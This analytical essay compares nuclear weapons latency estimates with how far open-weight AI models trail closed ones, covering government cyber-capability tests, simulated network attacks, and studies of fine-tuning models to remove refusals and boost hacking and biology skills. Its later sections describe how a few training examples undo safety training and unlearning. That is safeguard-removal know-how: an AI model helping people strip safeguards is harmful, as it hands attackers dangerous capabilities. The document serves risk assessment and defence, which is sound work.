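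A government trying to slow a programme can use the same logic to see where interference would be wasted. Harney (2007) presented the task list in a Stanford talk, *Anatomy of a Project to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, as groundwork for comparing ways to slow a programme.

Sagan thinks the estimates could be wrong in either direction. They assume an organisation as competent as the American one, which would make them too short for most new programmes. But they also assume American standards of testing, safety and reliability, and no secret preparatory work, which could make them too long. The model allows 40 weeks to finalise the design, for example, but a government that had lower standards or had bought a design could be quicker. Sagan does not say which error is larger, and the study alone is not enough to determine this.

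### Simulating many attempts

An estimate that gives each task one fixed duration also tends to be too short when tasks run in parallel, even if each duration is the task's true average. Suppose a project needs two independent lines of work at once, and each is equally likely to take 12 or 24 months. The project takes 12 months only if both lines do, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it takes 24, so it averages 21 months. A planner who used the average for each line would predict 18. With more parallel lines, at least one is more likely to run late.

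The latency tool developed at Texas A&M University can take account of this because it simulates the project with durations that vary at random. Charlton's *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool* describes it as a stochastic Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens mark how far the work has got, and "stochastic" refers to the random durations. An activity can begin only when each of its inputs has a token, and when it ends it releases a token to whatever comes next. Repeating the simulation many times gives a spread of finishing times as well as an expected one.

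Charlton assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, that the analyst knows the network of possible paths, and that the analyst can estimate how long each activity takes. The first assumption matches the definition of latency as the time from the decision to try. The other two are much harder to meet, particularly for a secret programme.

The tool's designers also wanted it to reflect how much a state wants the bomb. According to the project description from NSSPI, the university's institute for nuclear security, the estimate would account for motivation and willingness to spend, and the tool would simulate how a state chooses among paths given its circumstances. To model that choice, the dissertation *Nuclear Weapons Latency* scores each path on several attributes and combines the scores. This might make the most likely estimate more accurate in some cases, but the gain is doubtful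 because the method adds many assumptions. An analyst who has to guess a foreign leader's preferences may only move the uncertainty from the timetable into the scores.

The dissertation checks the tool against history, starting with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. Some settings raised the expected time in that case, and others widened the spread. The dissertation then examines Pakistan and South Africa. In the Pakistani case, it finds that A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who brought enrichment know-how home from Europe and later supplied other countries, changed the path that Pakistan took. Surprisingly, he may have had little effect on how long Pakistan took to build a weapon, because another path might have been about as fast.

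When the tool was applied to South Korea, which was considering new fuel facilities, it showed that each of the three technologies examined would shorten the country's latency, and that commercial uranium enrichment would shorten it most. The tool is probably best used for comparisons like this. If the analyst misjudges a task common to every option, all the estimates will be wrong, but the ranking may still be right.

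NSSPI planned to test the tool on all known weapons programmes, including unsuccessful ones. The three historical programmes in the dissertation all succeeded, as did India's, the subject of a later master's thesis, so these cases can't show whether the tool would overestimate a programme that failed.

### How long earlier programmes took

*Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis* (Zentner, Coles and Talbert, 2005), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report for the US Department of Energy, compiles what was known about the history of many countries' efforts to enrich uranium or to produce and separate plutonium. Sagan praises it for including failed and abandoned efforts.

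According to the table Sagan reproduces, 18 countries took an interest in centrifuge enrichment and seven (39 per cent) succeeded in producing significant quantities. The average time was eight years to a pilot plant and 14 to production. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 countries succeeded, with averages of six and ten years. The production averages include only countries that reached production, so the 14 years should be read together with the 39 per cent success rate. Some entries are based on very little data, and the shortest average for any enrichment method, three years, comes from a single country.

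Harney's project also used centrifuges and, on paper, took six and a half years, weapons included. Historically, countries using centrifuges have taken more than twice as long on average to reach production. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Harney and colleagues looked for the earliest date a determined and competent state could achieve, while the historical average includes countries that were in no hurry and some that wanted only reactor fuel.

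Zentner and colleagues recognised that times varied widely with foreign help and the maturity of a country's industry, but they judged their averages representative of current efforts. Sagan objects that export controls have tightened over the decades, so a late starter faces obstacles that early ones did not. Smuggling networks and advances in related technology may have the opposite effect. The averages also mix urgent programmes with slow ones. Sagan adds that taking the shortest time on record as a worst case does not solve the problem, because the record includes advanced industrial states whose speed a poorer country could not match.

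Urgency is especially hard to account for because it may itself depend on latency. Sagan points out that officials who favour a bomb can argue for it more easily when it looks close, and that a leader who holds power only briefly can finish a bomb only if the work is short. A state's latency can therefore affect whether it decides to build a bomb, even though the definition of latency treats that decision as separate.

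### Bad management and fast successes

Jacques Hymans offers a political explanation for some of the slow programmes. As Sagan summarises the argument, regimes built around one ruler, who buys support with state resources and faces no checks, take longer to master nuclear technology and fail more often between one stage and the next. In Romania, for example, the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the programme and hired scientists mainly according to whether they would promote her for the Nobel Prize in chemistry. A US commission on weapons of mass destruction called Libya "an inept bungler". Hymans puts North Korea in the same class.

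Sagan finds the approach promising but raises two cases that are awkward for it. North Korea produced fissile material despite sanctions. It tested a device in 2006 that apparently fell short of expectations, and another in 2009 that most observers considered successful. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, there was massive corruption, and laboratory officials exaggerated their progress out of fear. Yet after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

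Neither case refutes Hymans. North Korea's first test came some 15 years after it took plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor, which fits a claim that such regimes are slow but counts against a claim that they fail. The CIA underestimated how close Iraq was to a bomb, but Iraq had still not finished one, and a better-run programme might have.

Fast successes show how much organisation and priority can achieve. The Manhattan Project went from its start in 1942 to a test in July 1945, about half of Harney and colleagues' normal time, even though it had to invent much of the technology. But it had the resources of the world's largest economy in wartime, so it is weak evidence about management alone. In a US government experiment of the 1960s, two physicists produced a credible bomb design after three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"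 Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003). They needed only a paper design, so they did not have to make the bomb material or build the large organisation that making it requires. Bad management probably does the most harm in that industrial work, where hundreds of people must deliver on time and report problems honestly.

An estimate of latency should therefore allow for management, but the size of the correction is unclear because Hymans's cases indicate only its direction.

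### Estimates against outcomes

Few time estimates have been properly tested, because most predict how long a country would take after a decision it never made. One example is *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues. Sagan reports that it sorted countries without nuclear weapons into three groups. It estimated that nine with access to fissile material, including Japan, West Germany, South Africa and Sweden, could have a bomb within a year. Fifteen with a reactor but no separated material would need four years, and all others would need at least six.

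Of the nine countries in the one-year group, only South Africa went on to build weapons, so later events cannot show whether the estimates for the other eight were accurate. The study also placed Israel in the four-year group, although most historians believe it already had weapons. Sagan considers the six-year figure for starting from nothing particularly low, since it seems to assume that suppliers would cooperate. He also calls the book a "self-denying prophecy", because its warnings contributed to later measures against proliferation. A forecast that leads governments to act may look wrong afterwards even if it was right when it was made.

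The same is true of the Iranian estimates. More than four years after an official first gave an estimate of one week, Iran has no known weapon. This is not evidence against the estimate, which covered only the time Iran would need to produce material for a weapon once it decided to. US intelligence judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

In Iraq, the clearest case in which outsiders could compare an estimate with the facts, the estimate was too long. Historical averages suggest that engineering estimates tend to be too short, so no simple correction would fix both errors. Sagan proposes studying the time between a state's first fissile material and its first weapon, but warns that the dates are often unknown and that states did not all pursue weapons with equal urgency. Only ten countries have ever obtained nuclear weapons, so even perfect dates would give a small sample.

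## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

The spread of AI models is easier to date than the spread of nuclear weapons because developers announce their releases and outsiders can test the models. The usual measure is the open-model lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a level of capability after the closed frontier reaches it.

To calculate it, a researcher takes an open model's score on some test, finds when a closed model first scored at least as high, and subtracts the dates:

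lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI also found that its cyber capabilities (its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems) were similar to those of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 131 days earlier, a lag of 4.3 months.

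On CAISI's tests of overall capability, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on one general index, pairs GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of cyber test, and GLM-5.2 matched a different closed model on each. The lags below use release dates from Epoch AI, a research group.

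| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Release of the closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index on the tracking page | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

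The same weights trailed the closed frontier by three to seven months, depending on the test, so a lag figure means little without the name of the test.

### Tests of cyber capability

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models it chose as candidates for the most cyber-capable open model. The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. This held at every level of difficulty, though the expert comparison is based on only eight tasks. V4-Pro did about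 as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 but then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro trailed the frontier by at least seven months on this test.

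Open models are probably further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because the model can't sustain a long plan. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability was in the range of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, yet it solved none of the challenges in two sets of long tasks.

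AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure rests on only two models, and AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change. It also warns that it made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly, which would make the true lag shorter than the measured one.

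The open models were also cheaper to use. AISI allowed each run of the simulated attack 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. The per-task costs are the fairer comparison because a cheap run that stalls early achieves less, but an attacker could still make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

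Within weeks, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a stronger open model, Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in July, just before its weights were due to be released. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the attacker hijack the target, whereas the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

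Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. One in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and a failed one doesn't prevent another, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a real network the first failed attempt might alert someone.

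### General indexes and what they count

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score, much like the item response method that Smith and Spaniel applied to countries. A model's index value is the one that best fits all its scores, so researchers can compare models released years apart, even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

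In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. This is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

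The estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better. In the 2025 analysis, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. If the open model had to score higher, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four.

The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, a rough estimate that is closer to the stricter figure. The lenient rule shortens the lag in months but doesn't affect the gap in points.

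Epoch AI also has a cyber version of the index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well models can construct attacks. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months on this index in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the leading open model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the best closed models had reached 171. They add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

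The six-to-seven-month lag is measured to October, but Z.ai released the weights in late August. The lag at release was roughly four to six months, which is within AISI's range. After a release, an open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two organisations comes from the end dates they used.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports both the lag at release and the running lag, using a different general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same day. The lag at release is the better measure of how quickly open developers catch up, while the running lag is more useful for knowing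 how old the best freely available capability is today.

Some of the difference between the general and cyber lags remains even when both are measured for the same model at the same release date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. That puts the cyber lag at about five months when the weights came out, against two months on Raschka's general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

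### Training for the test

Developers may train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which would make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, show a similar pattern in a single model:

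| Test | Available to developers? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The mathematics test can't show a gap, because every model gets nearly full marks. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

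Training for the test is one possible explanation, but private benchmarks may also be harder or cover different skills, and rewriting a whole program takes longer than fixing one fault. Researchers would need public and private versions of the same test to separate these causes. Until then, a lag measured only on public benchmarks is best read as a minimum.

### Unreleased models, sudden jumps and withheld weights

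Closed developers do not release everything they have. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that a laboratory may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, which would again make the true lag longer than the published one. Outsiders do not know how large this error is, and it probably grows when developers hold back their strongest models for safety reasons.

The lag also varies around its average because open and closed models both improve unevenly. On the tracking page's index, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 but 2.2 months for V4-Pro in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, it disappeared at one point in 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. Raschka's index puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

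The closed frontier also sometimes jumps ahead of its trend. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Open models that stayed on the old trend, five months behind, would have needed about a year to match it. Epoch AI treats Mythos 5 as part of the same jump, but AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with it only about five months after Mythos 5's release.

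Open models may have caught up even sooner. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) argues that Z.ai's August model already had similarly strong abilities. But that model scores 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the later date is the safer estimate. Either way, open developers reproduced the jump much faster than the trend implied. This is only one case, but it suggests that recent lags are a better basis for forecasts than an extrapolated trend.

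Delays in publishing weights distort the measure in the opposite direction. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but withheld the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. These delays lengthen the lag for everyone else, although the developer already has the capability.

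Some developers of open-weight models keep some of their models closed. Epoch AI's data, for example, list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's service. If every leading open developer stopped publishing weights, the open-model lag would grow by a day every day, even if the developers stayed as close to the frontier as before. The lag is therefore a poor measure of the latency of a company like Moonshot or Alibaba, or of a government that could get access to their unpublished models.

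### Preparation time for defenders

AISI measures the lag mainly because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a capability, their developers can monitor users and cut off those who misuse it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equivalent model without those controls.

Anthropic tried to use this window by giving Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and their head start ended within about five months, when GLM-5.3 arrived.

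Finding a flaw doesn't yet protect anyone. Someone has to write a fix, and users have to receive and install it, so the time left for finding flaws is

search time = lag − wait for access − time to repair and install

Suppose the lag is five months, defenders get the closed model one month after it first reaches the capability, and repairs take three months to reach users. That leaves defenders one month to search for flaws. A five-month lag would not fully protect a hospital or power company that takes a year to update its equipment, however early defenders started.

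Fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced working attacks on six recent releases, which cost about $1,000 each. Once an open model is this capable, defenders also have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. A longer lag between closed and open models would not solve that problem.

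### When a capability becomes available, and to whom

The open-model lag measures only how long one resource, the model weights, takes to become openly available, much as breakout time measures only how long a state needs to produce the material for a bomb. Unlike enriched uranium, which stays with the state that produced it, published weights become available to every actor on the same day. In the notation T(actor, capability, resources), a release adds the weights to everyone's resources, but it shortens T only for actors who were held up by not having them.

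Many people cannot run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even for the smaller GLM-5.2, CAISI used cloud servers with specialised data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on consumer hardware trail the frontier by about a year or less. People without the chips to run larger open models can still buy access from outside companies that host them.

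AISI's simulation starts with the attacker already inside the network, so a high score does not show that a beginner with the same weights could break into a company. A criminal group that already has stolen passwords may need only the model, and could launch its first attack soon after the weights are released. Someone who has no way into a network and doesn't know how to set up and direct the model could still be months away from an attack, or might never succeed.

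## What fine-tuning can add to downloaded weights

The tests used to estimate the open-model lag mostly measure a model as its developer released it, but anyone who has the weights can train it further. To estimate that person's latency, an analyst needs to know how much more capable they could make the model and what that would cost.

A released model can fall short of its latent capability because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, or because it lacks a skill that more training or a better tool would supply. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that developers of open models have often estimated possible harm from how often the released version refuses requests. That measure misses skills the model could gain, and it stops being informative once someone trains the refusals away. The European think tank CFG reports that thousands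 of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

One team may get a model to complete 40 per cent of a set of tasks, and a second team with better data may get the same model to 55 per cent. If c₁ to cₙ are the scores from n attempts,

latent capability ≥ the highest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

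This holds only if the test is sound, since leaked answers or faulty marking can push a score above the model's real ability. METR (2025), a research group that reviewed OpenAI's methods, reports that an early version of one biology test overestimated performance, so OpenAI had to correct the test and retest every model.

Tse and colleagues agree that ordinary tests give a lower bound, but their framework also describes simulated tampering as a way to get a tighter upper bound. A fine-tuned model's score is a reasonable upper bound on what people will get from the same weights by prompting alone. But it is an upper bound on what fine-tuning can achieve only if the testers were at least as good at fine-tuning as anyone who tries later, which nobody can know in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, states that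 it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

The bound on what the weights can be made to do must also specify the money, data and skill available. With enough further training, even a file of random numbers could become a frontier model, because developers start from random numbers themselves. It is therefore more useful to think of latent capability as a curve that rises with effort than as a single score. Each sound test gives a point on or below that curve.

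### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers set the level of effort by describing an adversary with technical expertise and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The adversary can also collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but it cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This description covers most of what a latency claim needs, but it doesn't specify a period of time, so the study can show what an adversary could achieve with that budget but not how soon.

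The team worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, using the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. It first made a version that almost never refused, then trained for skill in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology the training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. One test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, so its score did not measure what the weights could do. The tuned model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20 per cent. However, it stayed below the human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data specifically for that weakness.

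The main closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 with its refusals removed. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, then ran four tests of its own with OpenAI. On these, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. So the finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 depends partly on whose tests one uses.

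Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed anything in the simulated networks without hints. Most of the biology gain had come from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped here, because gpt-oss had not been refusing these tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed in general ways, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

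The researchers tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising, and the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional-level puzzles at least once if given 367 tries at each. That many tries are practical on a private copy of software, but hardly on a live system where failures raise alarms.

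OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune them in the same way because, it said, it lacked the capacity to do so for every model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed best of the four on most biology tests, but fine-tuning the others would probably have narrowed or closed the gap. The comparison therefore tends to overstate what gpt-oss added to the models already available, so OpenAI's case for releasing it is stronger than the results suggest. But it also understates how capable someone could already have made those models by fine-tuning them.

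METR's review adds some reassurance about the methods. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR had to submit its account for OpenAI's approval. The review also didn't cover actors with more resources than the imagined adversary, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

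All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have long overtaken them, so the scores show little about what people can do with open weights today. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, described a similar test of its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more uplift on weapons-related or cyber tasks than existing open models. This training corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's work. Thinking Machines describes no second stage of training for skill in biology or hacking, so its result reflects a less thorough attempt to bring out the models' capabilities.

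### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

A product release in August 2026 gave better evidence of how much further training can add. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote in its launch post, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai repeats in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that both versions have the same base model and that every gain came from post-training. This makes the pair a natural experiment, in which the expensive first stage of training stays fixed and only the later stage changes. These are some of the scores that Z.ai published:

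| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Attacking hardened software (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Building working attacks within six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Difficult academic questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 54.7% | 62.5% |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, and its successor was only a little better. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, and its successor did two to three times as well at that task.

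This improvement probably reflects greater skill and owes little to removing refusals. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, had tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The improvement also appeared outside Z.ai's own tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index.

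British and American government testers had measured GLM-5.2 as released. Their tests were accurate about the lag but could not show what the same base model would do after more training. Within weeks, their results no longer represented the most an attacker could get from those weights.

It is harder to say who else could have done this. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, but it also had the data, methods and staff that produced them. Z.ai does not state in the model card whether the new training started from the published weights or from an earlier version of the model, and it may have begun the work before June. An outsider who started from the download on release day would have been worse off in all these respects.

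The amount of work was also large. Post-training of this kind needs environments, which are simulated workspaces where the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Z.ai needed more of them than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to make some. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the release, attributes the success largely to an exceptionally skilled organisation with close ties to Tsinghua University and, reportedly, a billion dollars in annual revenue. Z.ai described the extra effort only as "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". Without amounts, nobody can compare that effort with the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's adversary.

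GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence of the weights' latent capability, but weak evidence of how long most people who hold them would need to bring it out. A rival laboratory might have managed something similar in months. A small criminal group almost certainly could not have done so by August, although the skill needed for fine-tuning is becoming easier to acquire.

OpenAI's cyber training barely helped, while Z.ai's helped a great deal. The models differ, so no firm comparison is possible, but the failures OpenAI recorded suggest an explanation. Its model mismanaged long tasks, and training on 264 hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix that. Z.ai trained on many kinds of long-running software work. If this explains the difference, a test that trains a model only on examples of the dangerous task may miss much of the capability that broader training would bring out.

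Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at building attacks grew more than the company had intended. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A definition that measures latency from the moment an actor decides to try fits this case poorly, because a company that only wants a model that is better at programming may acquire, and then publish, a capability it never sought.

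GLM-5.3 is also a success that its developer chose to announce. noze describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Flash, with new post-training on an unchanged architecture. Laboratories rarely publicise training runs that added nothing, so the typical gain from another round of post-training is probably smaller than these cases suggest.

### How much fine-tuning a defence can withstand

Developers who want to publish weights safely try to make the dangerous part of the curve expensive to reach. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or train the finished model so that its safeguards survive later changes. In either case, "the defence resists fine-tuning" is incomplete without the amount of fine-tuning. A budget can be converted into time:

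time to break the defence = data needed / data collected per day + computing needed / computing available per day

For example, suppose a defence fails only after an attacker has trained on 2,000 specialist examples. If the attacker's team can prepare 50 examples a day and the training takes five days, the defence delays them by 45 days. An attacker with five times as many specialists but no more chips would be delayed by 13 days. A defence that fails after ten examples adds no more than a few hours of preparation and a short training run. These figures are invented, but they show why the same defence adds different amounts to different actors' latency.

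Fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards added after the first stage of training. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that a few steps of fine-tuning often reverse the effects of current methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers have defeated leading methods for making models forget, known as unlearning, with as few as ten training examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. A safeguard that ten examples can remove barely delays anyone who can fine-tune a model.

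Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard nearly as much work as retraining the whole model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, calls this work promising but finds that developers have so far struggled to make it robust. Some evaluation methods also make a safeguard look more durable than it is, so the published tests need careful reading.

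When researchers break a defence with ten examples, they prove that ten can be enough, which sets a firm limit on the protection the defence offers. When a defence survives a thousand examples, they have shown only that those examples, used in that way, were not enough. Someone may later find a more efficient method, just as a later team may get a higher score from the same model, so a successful defence test gives only a provisional estimate of how long the defence will delay attackers.

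Filtering the training data has more support, since later users cannot simply reactivate knowledge a model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far more strongly than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. These results show which defence is stronger, but estimating the days or dollars needed to overcome either would require knowing how much fine-tuning each one withstood.

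There is also evidence against relying on filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text, and found that fine-tuning may recover harmful capabilities that filtering was supposed to prevent. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies while running it. This matters more for an expert who already has the relevant documents than for a novice, who may not know which ones to look for. Filtering would then delay the actors furthest from having the capability but do little to slow those closest to it.

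OpenAI's study includes a small test of reducing the training data on a subject instead of removing it all. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous content and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It did not make these cuts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both models received the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had apparently made no difference. The researchers found this reassuring in one respect, since an attacker might not gain much by quickly restoring such data. But a model can probably learn most of what it needs from half of a large collection, so the result is not strong evidence against removing a subject entirely.

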